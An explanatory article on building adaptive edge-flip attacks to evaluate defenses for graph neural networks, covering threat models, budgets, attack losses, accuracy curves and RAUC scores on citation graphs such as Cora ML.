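# Constructing adaptive attacks against defended graph neural networks

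## What a structure attack is, and what makes it adaptive

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that forms a network, such as papers that cite one another or proteins that interact. One of its most common tasks is node classification, in which only a few nodes have labels and the model predicts the rest from each node's features and the nodes it links to. In a structure attack, the attacker adds or removes a few links, without changing anything else, so that the model misclassifies nodes it previously classified correctly.

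Researchers have published dozens of defenses against structure attacks, but they tested most of them only against attacks computed on an undefended model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with full knowledge of the defense and optimizes it against the defended model itself. Defenses usually appear much less robust under adaptive attacks.

### Node classification on a citation graph

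Citation graphs are the standard test bed. One of them, Cora, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and seven topics, and the task is to assign each paper its topic. The model takes two matrices as input. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every paper, with a 1 where a citation links two papers and a 0 elsewhere. Researchers normally ignore who cited whom, so $A$ is symmetric. The feature matrix $X$ has a row for every paper and a column for each of 1,433 vocabulary words, with a 1 where the paper contains the word.

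The model that nearly all of this literature takes as its baseline is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. One layer of it computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \tilde A = A + I.$$

$H^{(l)}$ holds one row of numbers per node, and $H^{(0)}$ is just $X$. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node a link to itself. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix that counts each node's links, self-link included. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. For a single node $i$ the same layer is easier to read:

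$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\; h_j^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right),$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of $i$'s neighbours together with $i$ itself and $d_i$ is the size of that set. So each node takes a weighted sum over its neighbourhood, and a neighbour with many links of its own counts for less. The usual GCN stacks two such layers and turns the final numbers into class probabilities.

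With 20 labelled papers per topic, Kipf and Welling's GCN classified 81.5% of Cora's test papers correctly. A plain neural network that used the papers' words but ignored the links between them classified 55.1% correctly. The links improve accuracy this much because linked papers tend to share a topic, a regularity known as homophily. Homophily also makes the links worth attacking, because the GCN's formula treats every link as genuine.

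### One added link

This example uses six papers and a vocabulary of two words, "gradient" and "protein". Paper 1 contains both words, papers 2, 3 and 4 contain only "gradient", and papers 5 and 6 contain only "protein". The links are 1–2, 2–3, 2–4 and 5–6. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, the example leaves out the trained weights and classifies a paper as machine learning if "gradient" gets the larger number and as biology if "protein" does.

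Paper 1 has one neighbour, so $d_1 = 2$, and paper 2 has three, so $d_2 = 4$. The attacker adds one link between papers 1 and 5, which raises both $d_1$ and $d_5$ to 3.

| Paper 1's averaged input | "gradient" | "protein" | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1/2 + 1/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.854$ | $1/2 = 0.500$ | machine learning |
| After adding 1–5 | $1/3 + 1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.622$ | $1/3 + 1/\sqrt{9} \approx 0.667$ | biology |

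The paper's text is the same as before and its old citation is still there. The new neighbour wins because it has fewer links than the old one, so the normalization gives it more weight. (Had paper 5 been a heavily cited classic, the attack would have failed.)

In a two-layer network, the change travels further. Paper 1's larger degree appears in the sum for paper 2, so paper 2's input also shifts, and that shift reaches papers 3 and 4 through paper 2. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) uses this effect in a class of "influencer" attacks, which change the prediction for a target by manipulating only other nodes.

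### What the attacker may do, and when

Zügner and colleagues distinguished structure attacks, which change $A$, from feature attacks, which change $X$. The defense literature deals almost entirely with structure attacks. A structure attack consists of edge flips, each of which adds or removes one edge, and the budget $\Delta$ is the maximum number of flips allowed.

Papers usually write the budget with the $L_0$ norm, which counts the nonzero entries of a matrix. If $A'$ is the perturbed adjacency matrix, the condition reads

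$$\|A' - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta.$$

The factor of 2 arises because the matrix is symmetric. A link between papers 1 and 5 occupies two cells, row 1 column 5 and row 5 column 1, so one flip changes two entries. In the toy example, $\Delta$ is 1 and the $L_0$ distance is 2. Zügner and colleagues avoided the factor by counting each pair of nodes once. The symbol $\Phi(A)$ denotes the set of all graphs within the budget.

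Even a tiny budget allows too many attacks to try them all. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers, so there are 3.7 million possible single flips and about 6.7 trillion ways to choose two. An attacker therefore needs a method for choosing which pairs to flip.

Timing matters as much as budget. In an evasion attack the attacker changes the graph after training, so the model's parameters $\theta$ stay as they were. In a poisoning attack the change comes before training, and the model learns from the damaged graph. In 2022 Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, wrote the poisoning attacker's task as an optimization on two levels:

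$$\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(A', X),\, y\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the GNN, $y$ the true labels, $\ell_{\text{train}}$ the loss that training minimizes, and $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ the loss that the attacker wants to increase, which may be different. The inner problem is to train the victim model, and the outer problem is to choose the $A'$ that maximizes $\ell_{\text{attack}}$. The outer problem is hard because every candidate $A'$ produces a different trained model. In an evasion attack, the inner problem uses $A$ instead of $A'$, so $\theta^*$ doesn't depend on the attack. The model is trained once, and only the outer maximization remains.

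Whether evasion or poisoning is more realistic depends on the application. In a citation graph, the unlabelled papers are normally present while the model trains (transductive learning). Zügner and colleagues argued that evasion, which assumes frozen parameters, is unrealistic there because the owner has to train on the manipulated data. Evasion fits a model trained once and later applied to nodes it has not seen. Most attack tools still start from evasion because it is the easier problem.

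A local attack targets one chosen node, while a global attack uses a single perturbed graph to lower accuracy over all the test nodes. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, the first algorithm for global poisoning. The local attack from the 2018 paper is called Nettack. Most defense papers test against one or the other.

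The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the data, the architecture, the trained parameters and every defensive measure. Mujkanovic and colleagues gave their attacker all of this and limited only the number of flips. Metattack's attacker knows the data but not the victim's architecture or weights, so it uses a stand-in model. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) classifies both Nettack and Metattack as "gray-box" because of this kind of partial knowledge.

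### Where defenses intervene

Some defenses change the graph. They assume that adversarial edges look different from original ones, for instance because, in a citation graph, adversarial edges join papers with no words in common. These defenses clean the adjacency matrix before the GNN uses it. Others learn a cleaner matrix alongside the model's weights.

Another group of defenses changes the training and leaves the architecture mostly unchanged. Such a defense might train the model on many randomly altered copies of the data and penalize differences between its predictions on those copies. Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked graphs, also belongs to this group, though the 2022 study excluded it.

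Other defenses change the architecture, usually to give suspicious neighbours less weight in the sum that each layer computes. The weights can come from a fixed similarity rule, a probabilistic model of the nodes, or a more robust kind of average.

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defenses along these lines and picked seven to attack, before running any experiment:

- Jaccard-GCN deletes every edge whose endpoints have too small a Jaccard similarity, the number of shared features divided by the number that either node has.
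- SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, rebuilt from only its largest singular values and their vectors.
- ProGNN learns a new adjacency matrix together with the GCN's weights, under penalties that favour a sparse, low-rank graph whose neighbours have similar features.
- GRAND blanks out the features of randomly chosen nodes, spreads the rest along the links, and trains an ordinary neural network to answer consistently across the random copies.
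- GNNGuard reweights edges in every layer by the cosine similarity of their endpoints' current representations and cuts the most dissimilar ones.
- RGCN represents nodes as Gaussian distributions instead of points and gives less weight to dimensions with high variance.
- Soft-Median-GDC swaps the weighted mean over neighbours for a differentiable approximation of the median.

Most of the seven defenses were little or no better than a plain GCN against attacks designed for them. *GPromptShield* (2026), a defense for a newer style of graph learning, still uses the study's perturbed graphs as a minimum test.

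### Transferred and adaptive attacks

Researchers usually test a defense with a transfer attack. They run Nettack or Metattack on an undefended GCN as a proxy model, save the perturbed graph, and feed it to the defended model. The optimizer chooses the edge flips without any information about the defense.

Designing a defense around the patterns of one attack and then evaluating it with the same attack is somewhat circular. Jaccard-GCN's filter is based on the observation that earlier attacks tended to insert edges between dissimilar nodes. When one of those attacks is used to test it, the filter removes most of the new edges, so the attacker has used most of the budget on flips that never reach the GCN, and the resulting accuracy looks excellent. SVD-GCN was similarly motivated by the trace that Nettack's edges leave in the spectrum of the adjacency matrix.

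An adaptive attacker replaces $f_\theta$ with the defended model and searches again. Against Jaccard-GCN, the attacker considers only edges that survive the filter, and many do. The link that flipped paper 1 in the toy graph would probably survive, because papers 1 and 5 share one of the two distinct words they contain between them. That gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.5, and only a very aggressive filter would delete such an edge. Penalties in the training loss are no safer in principle, because the attacker can add the same terms to the attack loss.

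Transfer attacks are a reasonable way to study how a defense fares against an uninformed attacker. Mujkanovic and colleagues conceded that a real-world adversary is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) starts from that position. It assumes that neither side knows the other's model or strategy, and it excludes attacks crafted against a defense's core mechanism. Transfer attacks cannot show that a defense is robust, however, because robustness concerns the worst graph within the budget, no matter who finds it.

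The logic is a pair of inequalities. For a fixed budget,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \min_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \text{accuracy}(A') \;\le\; \text{accuracy under any one attack}.$$

The middle term is the model's true robustness, which nobody can compute by enumeration because, as explained above, $\Phi(A)$ is too large. An attack finds one graph in $\Phi(A)$, and the worst graph in the set is at least as bad, so the model's accuracy on the attacked graph is an upper bound on its true robustness. A certificate is a proof that no graph in $\Phi(A)$ pushes the accuracy below some value, so that value is a lower bound.

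Suppose a transfer attack leaves a defended model at 80% accuracy, and an adaptive attack with the same budget leaves it at 65%. Robustness is then at most 65%, and the first attack was too weak to show this. A better attack might reduce accuracy to 50%. Further attacks can only lower the bound, and a failed attack proves very little because its search may have missed a damaging perturbation. Some recent defense papers limit their claims accordingly. *RGDM* (2026), which adds synthetic structure to the graph before training, includes a test in which the attacker perturbs the graph after that step, and claims robustness only "to these tested attacks at this fixed budget".

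### The precedent in image classification

Research on image classifiers had the same problem some years earlier, when some defenses were evaluated only against weak, fixed attacks. In that field, an adversarial example is an image with a small perturbation that makes the model err. Mujkanovic and colleagues date the turning point to 2017, when Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defenses and broke the seven that relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. Such a defense contains a component that makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker. Gradient-based attacks then fail, but adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who works around the component finds them.

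A later defense called k-Winners-Take-All is a clear example of this mechanism. Each layer passes on only its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the input alters which values are passed on, which makes the output jump. By design, the gradient at any one point therefore gives almost no information about what happens nearby.

Defenses kept failing even after adaptive evaluations became common. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses with an adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time of writing. Tramèr and colleagues then broke thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences, including k-Winners-Take-All, although almost all of them had come with an adaptive evaluation. A common fault in those evaluations was reusing an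 attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. But no single strategy worked on all thirteen defenses, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

The graph literature was slow to pick this up. When Mujkanovic and colleagues looked, they found only scattered exceptions to the habit of transferring attacks from a GCN. Two of these were the papers that introduced SVD-GCN and Soft-Median-GDC, whose authors had attacked their own defenses directly, and in both cases the new attacks still pushed the robustness estimate lower. An evaluation can therefore be adaptive and still too weak, on graphs as on images, so the quality of the search needs as much attention as its target. Mujkanovic and colleagues set out their own way of working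 as six steps:

1. Understand how the defense works, and which kind of defense it is.
2. Probe for obvious weaknesses, with edge flips transferred from a related model or with a search that needs no gradients.
3. Launch a gradient-based attack on the defended model, a cheap one first and stronger ones later; for poisoning, take the gradients through the training run.
4. Fix gradient problems by stabilizing, replacing or removing the offending component during the search, and restore the full defense for the final evaluation.
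5. Adjust the attack loss so that a higher value really does indicate a stronger attack.
6. Tune the attack's own settings, such as the number of steps, the learning rate and the optimizer.

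## Setting the budget, the loss and the score

Before the search starts, an evaluator must decide how many flips the attacker may make, which loss the search should increase, and how to turn a set of attacked graphs into a score. Each decision can distort the result. A poor loss makes a fragile model look robust, and too large a budget can make correct answers look like errors.

### Global and local budgets

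For a global attack, the budget is usually a percentage of the graph's edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues went up to 15%. One of their two datasets was Cora ML, a citation graph similar to Cora, with 2,485 papers and 5,069 links. Rounded down, a 15% budget on this graph allows 760 flips, which change 1,520 entries of the adjacency matrix. A 5% budget allows 253 flips, and a 1% budget allows 50.

An attacker with 760 flips can change only about one in 4,000 of the roughly 3.1 million pairs of papers in Cora ML. But the graph is sparse, so adding 760 links would still raise the average number of neighbours per paper from 4.1 to 4.7.

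A budget given only as a percentage of edges can mislead. Kipf and Welling counted 5,429 links in Cora, while Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) counted 5,278 in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, so a 5% budget allows 271 flips in one version and 263 in the other. The number of nodes under attack matters more than this difference. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) attacked a graph of about 169,000 arXiv papers in which only 29% of the nodes were test nodes. They computed the budget from all the edges, which they estimated gave the attacker about four times as many flips per attacked node as on the smaller citation graphs.

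The budget for a local attack is usually set as a percentage of the target's degree. The 2022 study allowed up to 200%. A node with 10 neighbours then has a budget of 20 flips, enough to delete all ten of its links and add ten new ones. At 70%, the same node has a budget of 7. For a node with a single neighbour, any budget below 100% rounds down to zero, so testing small relative budgets requires targets with more neighbours.

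The relative budget is meant to treat well-connected and poorly connected nodes alike, and some evidence suggests that it does. Mujkanovic and colleagues drew 120 targets per data split, 20 from each of six degree ranges between 1 and 25. With a budget of 100% of the degree, their attacks broke the same fraction of degree-1 targets (one flip each) as degree-5 targets (five flips each). With an absolute budget of, say, two flips, the score would have depended mostly on which nodes the evaluator picked.

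### When the budget changes the right answer

An adversarial perturbation is supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged. A person can check this by looking at a perturbed image, but not by looking at a citation graph. A paper that has lost its two original citations and gained three from another field may well belong to that other field. If so, a model that changes its prediction to that field is right, but the evaluation counts the change as a successful attack.

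Gosch and colleagues measured how often this happens on synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes. They linked two nodes with probability 0.63% if they were in the same class and 0.15% if they were in different classes, which gives roughly as many links per node as in Cora. They drew each node's features from a normal distribution centered on its class average, and a parameter $K$ set the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Because they knew how the graphs were generated, they could compute the most probable class of any node given its features and links. No classifier can do better than this, so they used it as the reference for the correct label.

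They then connected each target to nodes of the other class and counted how often the most probable class changed:

| Links added to the target | Correct label changes, $K = 1$ | Correct label changes, $K = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% |
| as many as its degree | 55.4% | 21.9% |
| its degree plus 2 | 99.4% | 51.7% |

At $K = 1$, the features alone allow 68.4% accuracy, and the links raise this to 91.7%. At $K = 3$, the features alone allow 92.6%. So the more a task depends on the links, the fewer flips it takes to change the right answer, and people use GNNs for tasks that depend on the links. For every node with more than two neighbours, a local budget of 200% of the degree is larger than any value in this table. Global budgets have no cap per node, so an attacker with 253 flips could use 20 of them on one paper.

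Gosch and colleagues use the term over-robustness for the opposite failure, in which the model keeps predicting the old label after the correct label has changed. Conventional scores count this as a success. For a GCN at $K = 0.5$ with a budget equal to the degree, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the measured robustness under a deliberately weak attack and 11.4% under Nettack.

The 2022 study nevertheless limited only the number of flips. The only other constraint Mujkanovic and colleagues found in the literature was Zügner and colleagues' 2018 requirement that the perturbed graph keep a similar degree distribution. They rejected it because the degree distribution is just one arbitrary property of a graph, and because it describes the whole graph and has no clear relation to a particular node's label. Zügner and Günnemann had also found that enforcing it hardly weakens an attack, so it acts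 like one more weak defense. Most of the papers under study counted only flips, and using the same rule kept the results comparable.

These are good reasons to drop the degree test. Gosch and colleagues give an even better one. An attacker who repeatedly swaps the endpoints of two random edges can rewire the entire graph without changing any node's degree. But these reasons don't answer their objection to the flip count. Nobody knows how to answer it on real graphs, which have no known generative model from which to compute the correct label. Their synthetic graphs have two classes and a simple structure, so the percentages above don't carry over directly to Cora ML.

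Changed labels are a less serious problem for comparing defenses than they seem. On the synthetic graphs, Gosch and colleagues found that correcting for them left the ranking of models the same when the attack was strong, but could reorder the models considerably when it was weak. This is another reason to use adaptive attacks. Changed labels are also a reason to pay most attention to small budgets, since a prediction that flips after one added link is much more likely to be a real error than one that flips after twenty.

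### What the attack should maximize

The attacker wants as many wrong predictions as possible. That number changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a gradient-based search needs a smoother substitute. For one node, let $z_c$ be the model's raw score for class $c$ (the logit), $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$ the corresponding probability, and $y$ the true class. The main candidates, all written so that the attacker wants them to be large, are:

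$$\text{cross-entropy:}\quad \text{CE} = -\log p_y$$

$$\text{logit margin:}\quad \text{LM} = \max_{c \ne y} z_c - z_y$$

$$\text{tanh margin:}\quad \text{TLM} = \tanh(\text{LM})$$

$$\text{probability margin:}\quad \text{PM} = \max_{c \ne y} p_c - p_y$$

A global attack averages one of these over all the nodes it targets. The masked cross-entropy of Geisler and colleagues averages only over $V^+$, the nodes that the model still classifies correctly:

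$$\text{MCE} = \frac{1}{|V^+|} \sum_{i \in V^+} -\log p^{(i)}_{y_i}.$$

All three margins are negative while the model is right and positive once it is wrong. Some papers use the name "Carlini-Wagner loss" for the logit margin and others for a clipped version, $\min(\text{LM}, 0)$, which stops growing as soon as the prediction is wrong, so it's worth checking which one a piece of code implements.

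Earlier work used cross-entropy by default because the model trains with it. Tramèr and colleagues had warned against this kind of choice in their work on images. They call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even an optimizer that finds the highest possible value may return an attack that fails, so this problem is separate from bad gradients.

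Cross-entropy can be inconsistent even for a single node. Suppose there are three classes, with the true class listed first, and an attacker is choosing between two perturbed graphs. On the first graph, the model's probabilities are (0.40, 0.45, 0.15), so it is wrong, and the cross-entropy is 0.92. On the second, they are (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), so it is still right, but the cross-entropy is 1.08. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy would pick the second graph. The logit margin suits local attacks because it ranks the two graphs correctly, with a positive value for the first and a negative value for the second.

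A global attack has an additional problem because the nodes share one budget. In a two-class task, for example, the model might give the true class a probability of 0.10 for node A, which it already misclassifies, and 0.55 for node B, which it classifies correctly. If the attacker can lower either A's probability to 0.001 or B's to 0.45, only lowering B's changes a prediction.

| Loss | Gain from pushing A | Gain from pushing B |
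|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.61 | 0.20 |
| Logit margin | 4.71 | 0.40 |
| Probability margin | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Tanh margin | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Clipped logit margin | 0 | 0.20 |

Under cross-entropy, the useless change is worth 23 times as much as the useful one. The logit margin has the same defect despite being the right choice for a single node. Under the tanh margin, B is worth about 16 times as much as A. (Masked cross-entropy ignores A altogether. B counts until its probability falls below 0.5 and then drops out of the average.)

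This also happens in real attacks. Geisler and colleagues attacked PubMed, a graph of 19,717 medical papers, with a budget of 1% of its edges. Because the attack maximized cross-entropy, it used much of the budget on nodes that the model had already misclassified. In some runs, accuracy dropped at first and then recovered almost to its original value while the loss kept rising.

They concluded that a good global loss should not reward the attacker for pushing nodes that are already misclassified, and should reward it more for pushing a correctly classified node the closer that node is to the decision boundary. If the neighbourhoods of the attacked nodes don't overlap and the number of perturbations needed to flip a node depends only on its margin, a greedy attacker with such a loss starts with the nodes that need the fewest perturbations and flips as many as the budget permits. The clipped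 logit margin fails the second requirement because its slope is the same for every correctly classified node. In the worst case, the attacker uses the whole budget on nodes that the model classifies very confidently and flips none of them.

Masked cross-entropy meets both requirements when there are two classes, but whether it works depends on the search method. Geisler and colleagues attacked an undefended GCN on Cora ML with a budget of 10% of the edges. They tried both a greedy search, which flips edges step by step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts fractional flips and rescales them to fit the budget. The GCN's accuracy on the clean graph was 82.7%.

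| Loss | Accuracy after greedy search | Accuracy after PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| Logit margin | 69.6% | 73.3% |
| Clipped logit margin | 70.9% | 75.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1% | 73.6% |
| Tanh margin | 65.3% | 66.2% |

Masked cross-entropy was the strongest loss with the greedy search, but with PGD it was weaker than ordinary cross-entropy because of the step that enforces the budget. Once a node is misclassified, masked cross-entropy has no gradient for the flips that caused the error, while PGD keeps reducing the weight of every flip slightly to stay within the budget. After a few steps the model classifies the node correctly again, and the node goes back and forth across the decision boundary. The tanh margin is steepest at the boundary and flattens only well beyond it, so PGD keeps pushing a node that has just crossed until it is a safe distance away.

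In the 2022 study's comparison across the defenses, the global attacks with the tanh margin or the probability margin reached the lowest scores in almost every case. With two classes, the probability margin equals $\tanh(\text{LM}/2)$, which is the tanh margin's curve with a gentler slope. An attack can gain at most 2 from any one node with either margin, while cross-entropy and the logit margin have no upper limit. These similarities may explain why the probability margin did so well even though it gives A and B almost equal value in the example above.

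No loss is best in every setting. When Geisler and colleagues transferred the PGD graphs from the GCN to their own defense, Soft-Median-GDC, the cross-entropy graphs lowered accuracy slightly more than the tanh-margin graphs (to 74.5% against 75.8%). Those graphs came from a different model, so the result has little bearing on a direct attack. Geisler and colleagues also found that focusing on borderline nodes matters less when the budget is large. The logit margin is a sensible default for local attacks, and the tanh or probability margin for global ones, with a second loss as a check if computing time allows.

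### The defense's own penalty terms

When a defense trains with extra penalties, the attacker can cancel their effect by adding the same terms to the attack loss, as Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest. For a penalty $R$ on the graph, this gives something like

$$\ell_{\text{attack}} = \text{TLM} - \lambda\, R(A'),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Under ProGNN's penalty on dissimilar neighbours, for example, a flip that joins two very different papers may lose most of its weight before it does any damage. With $R$ in the attack loss, the search favours flips that ProGNN has little reason to undo.

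Tramèr and colleagues advise against unnecessary loss terms, and the advice applies here because every extra term can make the loss inconsistent. For example, if flipping node B gains 0.40 but the required link carries a penalty of 0.50, the attack loss is highest for a graph in which B is not flipped. The attacker should therefore start with $\lambda = 0$ and add the term only if the defense turns out to undo the flips.

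Many penalties, such as GRAND's penalty for inconsistent predictions, affect only the weights. In an evasion attack the weights are already fixed, so the attacker can leave the penalty out. In a poisoning attack the penalty belongs in the training loss of the inner problem, because it affects the trained model, but not in the attack loss. Sometimes the attacker has to drop a term even from the training loss. Mujkanovic and colleagues ignored ProGNN's low-rank penalty when computing gradients through training because it is not differentiable.

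### From many attacks to one curve

The score depends only on the defended model's predictions, whatever loss the search used. For a global attack, it is the model's accuracy on the test nodes. For a local attack, it is the share of targets that the model still classifies correctly. The evaluator runs several attacks at several budgets and keeps the lowest score at each budget. Unlike choosing a model by its test accuracy, choosing an attack this way is fair, because the aim is to find, by any means, the graph within the budget that lowers the score most.

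A graph with fewer flips than the budget allows is also a legal attack. The accuracy curve $c(b)$ therefore takes the minimum over all attacks $a$ and all budgets $b'$ up to $b$:

$$c(b) = \min_{a,\; b' \le b} \text{accuracy}\big(A'_{a,b'}\big).$$

The 2022 study also tested each defense on the strongest perturbed graphs found for all the other defenses, though in most cases these lowered the curve only slightly.

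Here is an invented example with three attacks on one defended model:

| Budget (share of edges) | 0% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 12% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack | 80 | 77 | 75 | 72 | 69 | 66 |
| PGD | 80 | 74 | 70 | 71 | 62 | 58 |
| Transfer from a GCN | 80 | 76 | 73 | 74 | 68 | 65 |
| **Accuracy curve** | 80 | 74 | 70 | 70 | 62 | 58 |

At a budget of 9%, the best new attack leaves the model at 71% accuracy, which is worse for the attacker than the 70% already achieved with fewer flips, so the curve stays at 70%. Without this rule, it would rise between 6% and 9%, as if extra flips had made the model more robust, when the search had only found a weaker attack at the larger budget.

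### Area under the curve

It is hard to compare many curves by eye, so Mujkanovic and colleagues summarize each one by an area. For local attacks they use the ordinary area under the curve (AUC), up to the maximum budget of 200%. At that budget their attacks have broken virtually every target, so the area mainly measures how much budget the attacks need.

Global attacks have no such natural stopping point. Accuracy keeps falling even at unrealistic budgets, so the area would depend heavily on where the evaluator stopped. Mujkanovic and colleagues stop at the accuracy of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network that uses the features and ignores the links. Edge flips cannot affect it, so its accuracy $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the same at every budget. Once the GNN falls below this accuracy, its owner would do better to use the MLP instead, so further drops no longer matter. Geisler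 and colleagues reached this point on a network of 2.4 million products by flipping only about 2% of the edges, which brought a GNN down to the MLP's accuracy of roughly 60%.

The relative area under the curve (RAUC) is the area between the curve and this line:

$$\text{RAUC}(c) = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\, db,$$

where $b_0$ is the budget at which the curve reaches $a_{\text{MLP}}$, with straight lines between the measured points.

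Suppose the MLP in the invented example has an accuracy of 60%. The curve falls from 62% to 58% between budgets of 12% and 15%, so it crosses the line halfway, at $b_0 = 13.5\%$. Its heights above the line are 0.20, 0.14, 0.10, 0.10, 0.02 and, at the crossing, 0. Each of the first four strips is 0.03 wide and the last is 0.015 wide, so the area is

$$0.03\,(0.17 + 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.06) + 0.015 \times 0.01 = 0.01365.$$

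If the evaluator had run only the one-step gradient attack, the area up to a budget of 15% would have been 0.0198, or 45% larger, and the curve would still have been above the line.

The published scores are rescaled so that 0% is the MLP and 100% is a model with perfect accuracy. A perfect model's accuracy never falls to the MLP's, so the scale also needs a maximum budget. If that maximum is 15%, the perfect model's area in the example is $0.40 \times 0.15 = 0.06$, and the invented model scores about 23%.

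RAUC penalizes a defense that gains robustness by giving up much of its accuracy on the clean graph, because its curve starts closer to the line. It also gives little weight to large budgets, where changed labels are the main concern. But two models can have the same RAUC even if one is better at a 1% budget and the other at 10%, so an evaluation should also report the full curve.

Each RAUC, like any attack result, is only an upper bound on robustness, and this tends to make a defense look more robust than it is when compared with a plain GCN. Researchers have spent years developing attacks specifically for the GCN, and Mujkanovic and colleagues think their estimate for it is probably tighter than their estimates for the defenses.

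If the attacker may change features, the MLP no longer works as a baseline, because its accuracy falls too. For that case Mujkanovic and colleagues propose label propagation, which ignores the features and spreads the known labels along the links. In the version that Gosch and colleagues use, the class scores $F$ of all nodes follow from repeating

$$F^{t} = \alpha\, D^{-1/2} A\, D^{-1/2} F^{t-1} + (1 - \alpha)\, Y,$$

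where $D$ contains the degrees, $Y$ the known labels (with zeros for unlabelled nodes), and $\alpha$ sets how much a node takes from its neighbours. Since $X$ appears nowhere in the formula, changing it has no effect. Neither baseline holds up against an attacker who changes both features and links, and such an attack also needs an exchange rate between a changed word and a flipped edge. The 2022 study left that problem open.

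## First tests: the 2022 suite of perturbed graphs and brute-force search

Before writing a new attack, an evaluator can run two tests that need no gradients. For global attacks, the evaluator can run any new defense on the perturbed graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues released with their 2022 study, without changing the graphs. For local attacks, the evaluator can try every flip near the target, keep the most damaging one, and repeat. If a defense fails either test, a more sophisticated attack may be unnecessary.

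### What the suite contains

Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked the seven defenses and a plain GCN. For each model and budget, they kept the perturbed adjacency matrices that did the most damage. They call the collection a unit test, after the small automatic checks that programmers run on new code. It is a black-box test, so the user needs only the defended model's predictions.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, ran the suite on two defenses of their own and put its size at about 2,700 graphs. The graphs cover evasion and poisoning, budgets from 0 to 15% of the edges, and five random splits of the nodes into training, validation and test sets. If the total includes both datasets, that is about 17 graphs for each combination of dataset, setting, split and attacked model, enough to draw a fairly detailed accuracy curve. Both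 datasets are citation graphs:

| | Cora ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,485 | 2,110 |
| Links | 5,069 | 3,668 |
| Words in the vocabulary | 1,433 | 3,703 |
| Topics | 7 | 6 |
| Average neighbours per paper | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Links that join papers on the same topic | 80.4% | 73.6% |
| Flips at a 15% budget | 760 | 550 |

### Running it

1. Load a perturbed graph together with the split for which it was made.
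2. For evasion, train the defended model once on the clean graph, then classify the test nodes on each perturbed graph. Any step that cleans the graph stays switched on.
3. For poisoning, train a new model on each perturbed graph and measure its accuracy on the test nodes.
4. At each budget, take the lowest accuracy over all the graphs with that many flips or fewer. This gives one accuracy curve per split.
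5. Do the same with a GCN that has been tuned as carefully as the defense, and compare the curves or their RAUC scores.

The split matters most for poisoning. Li and colleagues point out that gradient-based attacks place nearly all their flips around the training nodes, which made up 10% of the graph in their experiments, or about 248 papers on Cora ML. Under a different random split, most of those papers would be test nodes, and the model would train on a part of the graph the attacker had barely changed. An evaluator who loads the wrong split would therefore overestimate the defense's robustness.

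Some defenses don't fit the evasion test. ProGNN learns its cleaned graph and its weights together, so it cannot clean a perturbed graph without retraining, which would turn the evasion test into a poisoning test. Li and colleagues therefore ran ProGNN only on the poisoning graphs.

The last step is easy to neglect. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned each model for both clean accuracy and robustness on a single split. Their tuned GCN has 64 hidden units instead of 16, twice the penalty on large weights, and a dropout rate of 0.9 instead of 0.5, so training randomly sets 90% of the hidden values to zero at each step. Tuning substantially improved the GCN and most of the defenses. If they had tuned only the defenses, some of the defenses' lead over the GCN would have come from the tuning.

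### Why failing means more than passing

Suppose a defense is claimed to keep 78% accuracy at a 6% budget, where a GCN keeps 70%. If the defended model scores 69% on even one of the suite's graphs at that budget, the claim is wrong, regardless of which model the graph was made to attack or how well the defense does on the other graphs.

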